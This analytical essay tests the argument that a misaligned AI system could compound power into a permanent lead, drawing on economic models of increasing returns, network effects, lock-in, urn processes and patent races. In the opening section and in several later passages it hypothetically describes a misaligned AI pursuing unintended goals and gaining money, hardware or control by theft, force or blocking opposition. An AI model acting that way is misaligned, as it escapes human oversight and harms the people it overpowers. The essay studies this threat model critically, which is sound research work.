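# Increasing returns, path dependence and winner-take-all markets as precedents for AI power

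## Compounding advantage and the argument about AI power

Compounding advantage means that having more of something makes it easier to get still more. Savings earn interest, which then earns interest itself, and a well-known scientist attracts the students and grants that lead to further discoveries. Economists have studied such processes in markets since the nineteenth century, and sociologists in careers since the 1960s. They now matter to the debate over artificial intelligence because some arguments about the dangers of AI assume that power compounds too.

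Power here means resources and abilities that serve a wide range of goals, such as money, computing hardware, knowledge, influence and force. Suppose a company builds a capable AI system that turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Power would probably help it achieve those goals, whatever they are. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could still use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. A misaligned system might gain power by outperforming people at tasks like trading or weapons design, or by running as a very large number of cooperating copies. People might also hand power over, as an army might hand over control of its drones.

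The next step in the argument is that advantages compound. Money buys hardware, hardware runs more copies of the system, the copies earn more money, and a system that began slightly ahead of everyone else ends up too far ahead to dislodge. This step is separable from the rest of the argument, because a system could do terrible damage with power that it gained all at once and held for a week. Compounding adds a reason to worry about a modest lead and to expect the result to last. Philosophers also dispute the earlier steps, such as whether AI systems will have goals of the relevant kind at all, and the history of markets and careers offers little evidence about that.

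The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The size of the lead needed depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require more than the ability to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from future attacks. The holder must also be willing to use the lead. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back, such as their wariness of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, would not hold back an AI system.

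### How advantages compound

In many markets, diminishing returns limit growth. W. Brian Arthur, the economist who modeled how early chance events can decide which technology wins, gives the example of Norwegian hydroelectric power in *Increasing Returns*. As the good sites run out, further hydro power costs more, so oil keeps a share of the energy market. With increasing returns, by contrast, each further unit of size, use or experience brings a larger benefit than the one before.

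On the supply side, the usual source of increasing returns is a large fixed cost, which a firm pays however little it sells. Varian (2001), in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, gives the example of computer chips, where a plant can cost several billion dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars. A firm with fixed cost F and a cost of c per extra unit has an average cost of F/n + c when it sells n units. If F is $4 billion and c is $5, a firm that sells 100 million chips needs $45 a chip to break even, while a firm that sells a billion needs only $9. The larger firm can make a good profit at a price that would ruin the smaller one. The advantage from growing further is much smaller, though, since going from one billion chips to ten billion saves only another $3.60 a chip.

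Learning by doing also works on the supply side, where costs fall or quality improves as a producer gains experience. A bakery makes its hundredth wedding cake faster than its first, and it spoils fewer cakes as it learns.

On the demand side, increasing returns come from network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Varian (1998), *Networks and Positive Feedback*, a set of lecture slides, uses fax and email as examples. A fax machine is useless if nobody else has one. Strong network effects can produce a winner-take-all market, in which one or a few competitors receive nearly all the reward. Arthur's example is Facebook's competition with Myspace. A single winner is less likely where people can easily use several competing services at once, which economists call multi-homing.

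Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or chance ones. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the gauge on more than half of the world's railway routes, 4 feet 8½ inches, to George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and saw no need to work out a new one. Engineers have mostly favored a broader gauge. But a new line benefits from matching the lines it connects to, and because track and wheels wear out at different times, each replacement has to fit the equipment still in use.

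The gauge is also an example of lock-in, a state that persists because each party would lose more by leaving it than by staying. A switching cost is what a user loses by moving from one product or supplier to another. Varian's household example is an ink-jet printer that costs $150 and takes $50 cartridges, which the owner buys reluctantly. Switching costs can be much larger for organizations. Varian cites a study in which installing a company-wide software system cost eleven times the price of the software. Lock-in gives the incumbent, the firm that currently leads, a hold over its existing customers, but competition for customers who have not yet chosen can be fierce, which is why the printer is so cheap.

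Sociologists reached similar ideas by studying scientific careers. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Robert K. Merton (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. This happened when scientists of unequal rank wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. One physicist recalled that when he was young, a famous colleague got the credit for something he had also worked out. Now he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have are given more. Recognition also brings better facilities, which improve a scientist's chance of further results. The general term for this is cumulative advantage, which means that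 early success raises the chance or size of later success.

Twenty years later, Merton (1988) added a case in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* that looks almost like an experiment. The geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two fully joint papers back to back in one journal issue, each as senior author of one. Other scientists cited the paper headed by Lewontin, who was then better known in the field, about 525 times, and the one headed by Hubby about 310 times. But the papers also differed in content. Hubby's described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, so readers may have cited Lewontin's more often just because they wanted the results.

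### Amplification, arbitrariness, permanence

People who invoke these processes tend to treat three claims as one: that a lead widens (amplification), that chance partly decides who leads (arbitrariness), and that the leader stays in front (permanence). Any of them can be true while another is false, so evidence has to address the specific claim being made.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, uses toy models of an urn of colored balls, whose contents change with every draw, to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for early events to shape the long run. In one model, drawing either color makes that color likelier next time, but brown balls multiply much faster than maroon ones, so brown ends up with practically the whole urn every time. Brown's lead widens and lasts, but luck doesn't affect which color wins. In another model, the urn starts with ten balls of each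 color, and each ball drawn is removed until one remains, which is then drawn forever. Luck determines the permanent winner here without increasing returns, since drawing a color makes it less likely next time.

Arbitrariness is especially hard to establish from real records. Suppose that researchers who succeed early also tend to succeed later. Each success may raise the chance of the next, as in an urn that starts with one black ball for success and one red ball for failure, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color. Or researchers may differ in talent, each with a fixed success rate p that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 and that past results don't change. The urn produces two successes in a row with probability 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The talent model produces them with the average value of p², which is also 1/3. The two models also give the same probability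 for every longer sequence of successes and failures.

This result extends beyond one urn model. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) proves that for every model of fixed talent plus luck, there is a model without talent, in which past results drive later ones, that produces statistically identical records. The converse also holds if the effect of talent can change over time. So a long run of success, or a very lopsided distribution of it, cannot by itself show that the leader emerged by chance. Experiments that assign early success at random provide much better evidence.

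Fourie (2026) faced this problem in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, which examines 1,262 articles from four journals. Citations two years after publication strongly predicted citations at five to eight years. Author and article characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in early citations, and the unexplained part predicted later citations almost as well as the explained part. This pattern is consistent with cumulative advantage but also, as Fourie acknowledges, with some articles being better in ways he could not measure.

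Fourie's estimates also show that whether a gap "widens" depends on whether it is measured in citations or as a ratio. On average, the gap in citations between fast starters and other articles grew, but his model predicts that the ratio shrinks. If two articles from the same journal and year have 10 and 20 early citations, the second starts with 100 percent more than the first but is predicted to have only about 66 percent more later.

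The same ambiguity matters a great deal for power. If a party's yearly growth is proportional to its size raised to a growth exponent p (not the success rate p above), its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size raised to p − 1. When p is 1, everyone grows at the same percentage rate, so a party that owns 1 percent of the world's wealth gets richer but still owns 1 percent. Power helps to get more power both when p is 1 and when it is higher, but only a p above 1 widens leads in relative terms and so leads toward domination.

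Merton doubted that compounding advantage was permanent. Nearly half of the American laureates who worked in universities had done their prizewinning research at five of them, which employed less than 3 percent of the country's faculty. He asked why the richest universities had not taken everything, and speculated that gifted young scientists dislike working in the shadow of their elders, that a rich university has to divide its money among many departments while a poorer one can concentrate on a few, and that governments may spread their grants on purpose. He expected leading departments to decline in time. Leading companies have lost their positions too. Evans and Schmalensee (2017) recall the internet start-ups of the late 1990s that raced to become the one winner in their markets. Many of the winners collapsed or shrank after the dot-com crash, and later arrivals overtook others. Facebook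 also overtook Myspace, which had the bigger network at first.

Page gives the formal version of this doubt. If a system has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other, then its long-run behavior does not depend on what happened early on. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain which of these conditions fails. For an AI system, the natural candidate is the last, because there may be no route back once the system can stop anyone from opposing it. Page also allows that the long run may be too long to matter, and a lead that lasted a thousand years would be permanent for most purposes.

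The argument about AI power requires that an early advantage grow and become permanent. It holds whether or not the leader got ahead by chance, because a misaligned system that led through ability would be no safer than one that led through luck. Chance matters more to anyone who hopes that a small early effort could change which system leads.

### Market share is not power

Much of the evidence on compounding comes from firms, and market share is a limited form of advantage. A dominant firm can undercut its competitors or buy them, but it usually cannot disable them. The law forbids it to burn down their factories or jail their engineers, and courts enforce contracts against it as well as for it. Its customers, staff and lenders can leave, and the founders of a failed rival can raise money and try again. Power in the broad sense includes the means to prevent all of this. Page argues that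 in many supposed cases of increasing returns, the exclusion of alternatives is what actually causes path dependence, and he extends the point to states that build up offensive weapons. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, expects increasing returns to be common in politics.

The law supports leading firms as well as restraining them, so market evidence does not necessarily understate how far an AI system's power could compound. A dominant firm does not have to defend its warehouses by force, because the state protects its property and collects what others owe it. An AI system that had taken money or hardware unlawfully would have no such help, and its victims would have a strong reason to join forces against it. A system that grew rich lawfully, through a company that owned it, would be much more like an ordinary firm, with the same legal protection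 and restraints.

### When a precedent counts

A past case is evidence about AI power to the extent that it shares the features the argument relies on. First, what the leader holds has to help it get more of the same. The railway gauge doesn't meet this condition because nobody rules through it. It has spread and lasted for two centuries, which is decent evidence that an arrangement can persist but poor evidence that a ruler can. Second, the leader's means against its rivals should be comparable to those an AI leader would have, and most firms have no such means.

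How leaders lose their advantage matters just as much. If leading departments decline because great scientists age and their students move away, that precedent applies to an AI system only if something similar would happen to it. Anyone who thinks it would not has to argue for that separately.

The cases must also be chosen by how they began, regardless of what happened later. A collection of famous monopolies will always make leads look lasting. Evans and Schmalensee note that a trade magazine described eBay as "unstoppable" in 2001. A fair sample would include every company that people described that way at the time, including those that hardly anyone now remembers.

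## Models of adoption: when an early lead becomes permanent

In the nineteenth century the economist Alfred Marshall asked what happens when several firms compete and each one's costs fall as it grows. He concluded that the first firm to get a good start would end up with the whole market, but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur took up the problem in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) by treating the market as a queue of buyers who arrive in an unpredictable order and tracking how their choices add up. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued this working paper, it took another six years and 14 rewrites to be published in a journal, as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

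### A queue of adopters

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half of the adopters, called R-adopters, prefer A, and the other half, called S-adopters, prefer B, perhaps because their businesses differ. When an adopter's old equipment wears out, the adopter chooses A or B and keeps it for good. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff from each rises with the number of people who have already adopted it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or advertise it.

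Suppose that R-adopters value A at 10 and B at 7, that S-adopters value A at 7 and B at 10, and that each past adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first each type picks its favorite. An S-adopter will take A only if 7 + 0.1a is greater than 10 + 0.1b, where a and b are the numbers of people who have adopted A and B, which means A must lead by more than 30. From then on everyone chooses A, because each choice adds to its lead. B can win in the same way.

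Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, which makes it a random walk. If the lead is d, its square becomes either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)². The average of these is d² + 1, so each adoption adds one to the square on average. Reaching a lead of 30 therefore takes about 30², or 900, adoptions on average. With 900 adopters, a lead of 30 means 465 users against 435. The race is effectively over at that point, but the winner has less than 52 percent of the market, so someone who looked only at market shares would think it was still close. If another 8,100 people then adopt, all choosing the winner, its share will be 95 percent.

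The order of arrival decides which technology wins, so the same people in a different order could have given B the market. An observer who knows the payoffs can still calculate the odds. If R-adopters valued A at 12 instead of 10, B would need a lead of more than 50 to attract them, while A would still need a lead of only 30 to attract S-adopters. A's chance of winning would then be 50/(50 + 30), or about 63 percent.

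This result depends on increasing returns. If past adoptions made no difference to payoffs, the lead would still change at random, but after 10,000 adoptions it would typically be only about 100, the square root of 10,000. Each technology would then have close to half the market. If popularity made a technology worse, for example by driving up the cost of its materials, both types of adopter would choose the technology that was behind once the lead grew large enough.

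The winner may not be the better technology in the long run. Suppose everyone is an R-adopter, and that each user adds 0.1 to the value of A but 0.2 to the value of B. The first adopter takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later adopter takes A too. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 27 if the same 100 people had chosen it. Arthur suggested the QWERTY keyboard as a real example, though other economists dispute it.

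Lock-in in Arthur's model also withstands only small subsidies. With A ahead by 1,000, it is worth 97 more than B to an S-adopter and 103 more to an R-adopter. A subsidy of 50 for B is therefore too small to change anyone's choice, but a subsidy of 110 would lead every new adopter to choose B and, if it lasted long enough, would drive A out. When the two were level, a government could have decided the outcome for almost nothing, so Arthur recommends acting early if there is a clear favorite. At that stage, however, nobody may know which technology to support.

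### When returns run out

Now suppose that the benefit from other users stops growing at 10, which a technology reaches with its hundredth user. A is then worth at most 20 to anyone, however many people use it. A newcomer that, even with no users, is worth more than 20 to both types wins the next adopter and everyone after that. Without the cap, the newcomer would have to be worth more than 110 if A had 1,000 users, and more than 1,010 if A had 10,000.

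The cap also makes it unlikely that A or B will win the whole market. Once both have 70 users, the difference in their popularity can never be worth more than 3, so each type keeps choosing its favorite. To win the whole market, one technology has to get more than 30 users ahead before the other reaches 70, which happens about 3.5 percent of the time. Arthur also saw that both technologies can share the market if the gains from experience run out.

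Bassanini and Dosi (1998), in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, showed that unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. They are not necessary because, if everyone is an R-adopter, A takes the market even with the cap, since B never gets its first user. They are not sufficient either. Suppose each technology starts with one user and gains 1 in value each time its number of users doubles. The value grows without limit, but A needs more than eight times as many users as B to win over the S-adopters, and one technology or the other gets that far ahead in less than 1 percent of cases.

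According to a later version of their paper, *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, the outcome depends on how strong the returns are compared with the variety among adopters. Dalle (1997), in *Heterogeneity vs. externalities in technological competition*, found the same trade-off in a model where adopters care about their neighbors' choices. In that model, the outcome changes abruptly as the balance shifts.

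Capped returns can be enough to keep out a similar rival that has fallen behind, but keeping out every possible newcomer requires returns that keep growing reasonably fast. If returns rise by 1 each time the number of users doubles, even a billion users add only about 30.

### Urns with a slope

The urn models of cumulative advantage can also describe adoption. If the balls in the basic red-and-black urn are users, each newcomer copies an existing user at random. The share of red balls always settles eventually, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Early luck therefore has a lasting effect, but it usually doesn't produce a monopoly.

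Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, studied a much wider class of urns, in which the probability of adding a red ball can be any function q(x) of the current red share x. The share tends to rise when q(x) is greater than x and to fall when it is smaller. When q is continuous, the share settles where q(x) equals x, provided that nearby shares drift toward that point. In the basic urn, q(x) equals x everywhere, so there is no drift and the share settles wherever early luck has taken it.

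One of their examples is a chemical reaction, but the same rule would fit newcomers who each ask three random users and copy the majority. The probability q(x) that a newcomer chooses a technology with share x is then 3x² − 2x³. A technology with 60 percent of users wins 65 percent of newcomers, and one with 70 percent wins 78 percent, so the leader's share tends toward 100 percent. An even split is possible in principle but unstable. Early choices matter more because each addition changes the share less than the last. Adding a red ball when 5 out of 10 are red raises the red share by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points when 500 out of 1,000 are red.

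Arthur and his coauthors also consider an industry in which new firms spin off from existing ones. If every new firm stays in its parent's region, the regions' shares behave like those in the basic urn. But if new firms have some chance of settling in each of the other regions, the shares converge on a single pattern whatever happened early on, so an early lead can disappear. With two regions and a 10 percent chance of moving, a region with 90 percent of the firms gets only 82 percent of the new ones, and its share falls toward half.

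A lead can survive the same leak if returns are stronger. If each newcomer copies the majority of three users, but one in ten then ends up with the other option, the leader keeps about 85 percent of the market. To close a gap, diffusion (the spread of a leader's knowledge or technology to others) likewise has to be large compared with the returns that keep the gap open.

### Expectations and compatibility

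Arthur's adopters look only at how many people have already chosen each technology. Someone who buys a telephone or picks a file format also cares how many people will use it later. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) modeled competition between firms whose customers must guess how big each network will be. In equilibrium the guesses are correct, but the same market can have more than one equilibrium, each with a different set of guesses.

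Suppose 1,000 people have to choose between two new messaging services, each worth 1 plus 0.01 for every user. If everyone expects the others to join the first, it is worth 11 and the second is worth about 1, so they all join the first, as expected. They could just as well have expected the second to win, and it would have. But if they expect the first to win, it wins even if the second is worth 5 without any other users. A service can therefore win without an early lead if people expect it to win.

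In Arthur's model, too, expectations can make lock-in worse. If both types of adopter gave up their favorite once it was only 20 adoptions behind, because they expected the leader to win, lock-in would take about 400 adoptions instead of 900. Expectations can also cancel out a leader's head start. Fontana (2008), in *Competing technologies and market dominance*, found that persistent doubts about a technology's future did this among standards for connecting office computers.

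Compatibility lets all the firms share the network effect, which remains as strong as before. If members of the two messaging services can write to each other, each service is worth about 11 however the users divide. The bigger service then has no advantage from its size, and nobody has to guess which will win.

### Links that attract links

These models have only a few competitors, whereas scientific papers and web pages number in the millions and new ones keep arriving. In the 1970s Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, modeled citations by assuming that a new paper cites an older one with probability proportional to the older paper's citations plus one. Without the extra one, an uncited paper could never be cited. Herbert Simon had earlier used the same principle, cumulative advantage, in a model of his own. Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999)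 applied a similar rule, called preferential attachment, to networks such as the web. New pages link to old ones with probability proportional to the number of links the old ones already have.

All of these rules produce very unequal results, with a few heavily linked pages and many obscure ones. In Barabási and Albert's model, older pages have more links. When there are t pages, the i-th page to arrive has links in proportion to the square root of t/i, so the 100th page has about ten times as many links as the 10,000th.

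But this ratio stays at ten however much the web grows, because every page's links grow at the same percentage rate. This is the case where the growth exponent is 1. New pages also bring new links, so an old page's share of the total shrinks. If the web grows a hundredfold, the old page's links grow only tenfold. Barabási and Albert describe this as the rich getting richer, which is true in absolute terms, but no page comes to dominate.

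*Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* analyzes networks in which a page with k links attracts new ones in proportion to k raised to some exponent. A single page ends up linked to nearly all the others if the exponent is greater than 1, but not otherwise. *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (2023) adds that when the exponent is greater than 2, there is some chance that one page gets all but a finite number of the links in an infinite network. With an exponent of 3, for instance, there is a 27 percent chance that every later page links to the first one.

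Real networks are much closer to the borderline. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (Golosovsky, 2018) reports exponents of about 1.25 for citations to papers and patents, and 0.8 to 0.9 for networks of coauthors and film actors. An exponent of 1.25 means a paper with twice as many citations as another gains new ones 2.4 times as fast. By itself, that should eventually produce one paper that nearly everybody cites.

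Aging is probably the main reason it hasn't. Golosovsky's measurements suggest that, after the first year or two, a paper's power to attract citations falls roughly as the inverse square of its age. Also, when the exponent is only slightly above 1, a single winner emerges only in a very large network. Early papers have less of an advantage than the simple model predicts, and some papers take off after years with few citations.

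### Better latecomers

In the basic model, a page can lead only by being older or luckier. Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, also gave each page a fixed "fitness", its ability to attract links. The probability that a page receives a new link is proportional to its fitness times its existing links, and its links grow as (t/i) raised to a power proportional to its fitness. A fitter page gains links at a faster percentage rate, so it eventually overtakes any less fit page, however late it starts.

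A better page may take a very long time to catch up, though. Suppose fitness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the tenth page has a fitness of 0.5 while the thousandth has 0.9. When the better page arrives, the older one has about six times as many links. The newcomer catches up only after the network has grown more than 300-fold, to about 316,000 pages. If growth stopped before then, the worse page would stay ahead, because existing links never move in this model.

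Fitness can also entrench a leader. For some distributions of fitness, one very fit page keeps a fixed share of all the links however large the network becomes, according to *Entropy rate of non-equilibrium growing networks* (2011). The leader then dominates because it is better, with little help from luck.

*Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web* (Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury, 2009) gives some evidence on how often latecomers win. It followed the pages of 17,500 web hosts for a year and picked out those that rose past 1,000 incoming links. If a page's new links depended only on how many it already had, the pages that started closest to 1,000 should have been the ones to pass it. But 48 percent of the pages that passed it had started further back and displaced pages with a better start. Many pages also vanished, at least 0.77 for every new one, and heavily linked pages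 seem to have been no less likely to vanish than others.

Kong and his coauthors estimated a page's talent from how fast it gained links, so the surprise winners they call "talented" may just have had good publicity or good luck. Golosovsky also shows that a model in which pages differ only in fitness leads to the same growth equation as preferential attachment, which makes talent as hard to distinguish from cumulative advantage here as it is in careers. The web data show that pages with a head start in links often lost it, but not that better pages overtook them.

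### Conditions for permanence

Adopters in Arthur's model can never switch, which makes a lead look safer than it might be. Suppose A has 1,000 users and is worth 110 to each of them, while a newcomer, C, is worth 50 plus 0.1 for each user it has. Nobody would move to C alone. If all 1,000 moved together, C would be worth 150 to each of them, so they stay with A only if switching costs each user more than 40 or if they cannot coordinate. Multi-homing weakens A's position further, because people can try C without giving up A.

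If C is compatible with A, its first customer benefits from all 1,000 existing users. C's value apart from its users then has to be just over 10, slightly more than A's, instead of more than 110. A lasting lead therefore depends on incompatibility as well as on difficult switching and returns that keep growing.

Even then, a good enough entrant will win, so whether the lead lasts depends on whether the leader's advantage grows faster than the quality of new entrants. Suppose A gains 1,000 users a year, so that its value starts at 10 and rises by 100 a year without limit, while the best available newcomer also starts at 10 but doubles in value every year. After five years A is ahead by 510 to 320, but a year later it is behind by 610 to 640, and new adopters choose the newcomer.

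These conditions apply fairly directly to an AI system whose power comes from people choosing to rely on it. Its position would be more secure if those people could not easily move their work to another system, and less secure if much better systems kept appearing. The conditions apply much less well to a system that takes what it wants by theft or force, because it does not need anyone to adopt it. The leader in these models is also passive and cannot buy a promising newcomer, copy it or stop anyone from building it, while an AI system with enough power might be able to do all three.

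## Models of rivalry: when leaders pull away and when they are caught

Unlike the technologies in the adoption models, companies and governments put their gains back into growth, and so do their rivals. The simplest description of such a contest leaves out strategy and makes each party's growth depend only on its size:

dx/dt = k·xᵖ

Here x is a party's size, dx/dt is the amount it grows per period, k sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. Suppose one party starts at 60 and the other at 40, so that the leader has 60 percent of the total and is ahead by 20. After 15 periods the outcome depends on p:

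| p | k | Leader | Follower | Gap | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 232 | 191 | 41 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 127 | 85 | 42 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 600 | 100 | 500 | 86% |

The gap grows in all three cases and ends up almost the same in the first two. But the leader's share falls in the first case and never changes in the second, so a growing gap doesn't show that a leader is heading for domination.

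When p is 2, the leader initially grows at 6 percent per period and the follower at 4 percent. By period 15 the rates are 60 percent and 10 percent. Less than two periods later, the formula makes the leader infinitely large while the follower is still at 120. Nothing real can grow infinitely large, so a shortage of something like energy or customers must lower the exponent first. How much the leader dominates depends on how long the fast growth lasts before the exponent falls.

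This matters even more when p is only slightly above 1. If p is 1.1, the leader also reaches 86 percent eventually, but only after growing almost six-million-fold. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and economic growth, uses a p of 2 for whole economies, and at that value the leader needs to grow only tenfold to reach the same share.

The exponent also determines how much better a follower must be to win. If p is 1, a follower with any advantage in k eventually overtakes the leader, much as a fitter web page overtakes an older one. If p is 2, the follower in this example needs a k more than 1.5 times the leader's, because its percentage growth rate must be higher from the start.

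### Copying the leader

In the models so far, each party keeps its knowledge to itself, which is hard to do. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that using information productively reveals at least part of it, and that people who change jobs take it with them. Patents are only a partial barrier, because it is hard to define where one idea ends and a similar one begins.

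Suppose that the follower also gains a fraction c of the gap in each period by copying:

dx₂/dt = k·x₂ᵖ + c(x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ is the leader's size and x₂ the follower's. If p is 1, any amount of copying reduces the leader's share. If the follower copies 4 percent of the gap per period (c = 0.04), the leader's share falls from 60 to about 55 percent in 15 periods, whatever the value of k. The absolute gap grows at the rate k − c, so it still widens if k is greater than c.

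If p is 2, the leader grows at a faster percentage rate than the follower unless copying offsets the difference. The leader's rate is k·x₁, and the follower's rate with copying is k·x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)/x₂. These are equal when c = k·x₂. At the starting sizes, this requires c = 0.001 × 40 = 0.04, and both parties grow at 6 percent.

The balance doesn't last, because the follower has to copy a larger share of the gap as it grows. By the time it reaches 400, it has to copy 40 percent of the gap per period. If c stays at 0.04, the leader has 74 percent of the total after 15 periods, compared with 86 percent without any copying. So when p is 2, copying has to speed up as growth does. When p is 1.1, tenfold growth by both parties raises the necessary c by only about a quarter.

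Copying of this kind can't put the follower in front, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The follower has to do something better than the leader to overtake it.

### Who wants the invention more?

The growth rule also assumes that everyone reinvests automatically. A firm that is comfortably ahead may choose not to, and Arrow showed why it might have less reason to innovate than an outsider.

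Suppose buyers want 100 − P units of a product at price P, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns a profit of 400. If a new process cut the unit cost to 40, the monopolist would charge 70, sell 30 units and earn 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it. Suppose instead that many firms compete, so the price is 60 and they sell 40 units in total. An outside inventor of the same process could charge them a royalty of 20 a unit and collect 800.

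A monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. It applies when a better process makes the old one worthless, but not when a second data center adds to the first. A party that gains power by accumulating more of the same thing therefore lacks this reason to slow down.

Arrow assumed that nobody except the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982 and got the opposite result. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) sets out both results. In the 1982 model, the monopolist and an entrant bid for a patent by spending on research, and whoever spends more gets it. If the entrant wins in the example above, it can charge just under 60, take all the customers and earn about 800, and the old monopolist earns nothing. If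 the monopolist wins, it earns 900, so it will spend up to 900 to keep the patent from the entrant, which will spend at most about 800.

The disagreement is therefore about what happens if the leader doesn't invest. If it would keep its old profits, the replacement effect weakens its incentive to invest. If a rival would take those profits, the leader has a strong reason to pre-empt the rival. For cases in between, let q be the chance that a rival will get the invention if the leader does not. The invention is then worth 500 + 400q to the leader and 800 to the entrant, so it is worth more to the leader only if q is above 75 percent.

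The size of the invention matters too. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger cut in costs:

| New unit cost | Worth to a safe leader | Worth to a leader certain to lose it to a rival | Worth to an entrant | Leader values it more if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 106 | 506 | 200 | 23% |
| 40 | 500 | 900 | 800 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 | never |

A leader in this example will compete hard to own minor improvements, even when the threat is fairly remote. But it never wants a radical improvement more than an entrant does, because the old process could not compete with the new one and the entrant would earn as much as a monopolist.

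Research is also much less certain than an auction. In a 1983 model by Jennifer Reinganum, spending more makes discovery more likely but never guarantees it, and the monopolist keeps its old profits until somebody succeeds. She found that the monopolist invests less than the entrant in radical inventions and in some smaller ones. Gilbert adds that when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to find examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

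Reinganum later extended the model to a series of radical inventions with many challengers, in which each successive leader invests less than any single challenger. Leadership would change hands often even if the leader invested as much as each challenger. With four challengers, for example, the leader would then make the next discovery only one time in five.

Pre-emption also assumes that the winner can't sell the patent. According to Salant's (1982) *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, if the patent can be sold, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. The monopolist can still keep its monopoly by buying the patent from the entrant. In the example with a new cost of 40, the patent earns 900 in the monopolist's hands and 800 in the entrant's, so both gain from a sale at, say, 850.

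### A head start in research

In Reinganum's model, past research does not affect the chance of discovery, so nobody can be ahead until someone makes the discovery. Other models let research accumulate, and their results are very different.

Suppose an invention takes exactly 100 units of work, and two firms that can work equally fast have done 11 and 10. If the leader works as fast as it can, it is certain to finish first, so the follower would only waste money by continuing. Once the follower gives up, the leader can slow down. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) describes earlier models without uncertainty in which an arbitrarily small lead is enough to make the follower give up and let the leader slow down.

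Uncertainty gives the follower a chance. If the leader needs one more breakthrough and the follower needs two, and each breakthrough is equally likely to come from either, the follower wins a quarter of the time. That may be enough to keep it in the race. In several models of this kind, however, making a breakthrough encourages the leader to invest more, so the follower's odds are worse than that.

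Simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert summarizes, suggest the opposite. A firm that has already done a lot of research can rely on it for a while and cut its spending, which gives the follower a chance to catch up. If research has diminishing returns, the follower always invests more than the leader. For example, if the chance of a discovery is proportional to the square root of all the research a firm has done, an extra unit raises that chance about twice as much for a firm with 25 units as for one with 100. Even when research has increasing returns, followers in the simulations try to catch up once they have accumulated enough knowledge.

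### What each side has at stake

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the leader or the laggard works harder when two firms compete over a long period. One of several effects they found is that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits, even though neither firm cares about the other's profits.

In a simplified example, two firms earn 30 each when they are level, because they keep undercutting each other, and a firm two steps ahead earns 120 while the other earns nothing. One firm is now a step ahead, and the next round will either double its lead or wipe it out. The leader has 90 at stake (120 − 30), while the laggard has 30 (30 − 0). If effort costs them the same, the leader works harder and the gap tends to grow.

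The difference between the stakes is 60, exactly the difference between combined profits of 120 when the firms are far apart and 60 when they are level. That is no accident. If L₂ and F₂ are the leader's and laggard's profits at a gap of two, and L₀ and F₀ are their profits when level, then

(L₂ − L₀) − (F₀ − F₂) = (L₂ + F₂) − (L₀ + F₀)

If the firms instead serve mostly different customers and earn 70 each when level, the leader has 50 at stake and the laggard has 70, so the laggard works harder. Gilbert describes a model by Jan Boone with a similar result, in which the most efficient firm will pay the most for a better process when competition is fierce, and the least efficient firm will pay the most when competition is weak.

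Pre-emption is another case of the same effect. The monopolist outbids the entrant because one owner can earn 900, while two competing firms can earn only 800 between them. The effect disappears if the parties are fighting over a fixed total, such as territory, because whatever one side gains the other loses. It could return if two evenly matched states spend heavily on guarding against each other, since a dominant state could save much of that money. A laggard may have more at stake and still lose because it can't pay for the effort.

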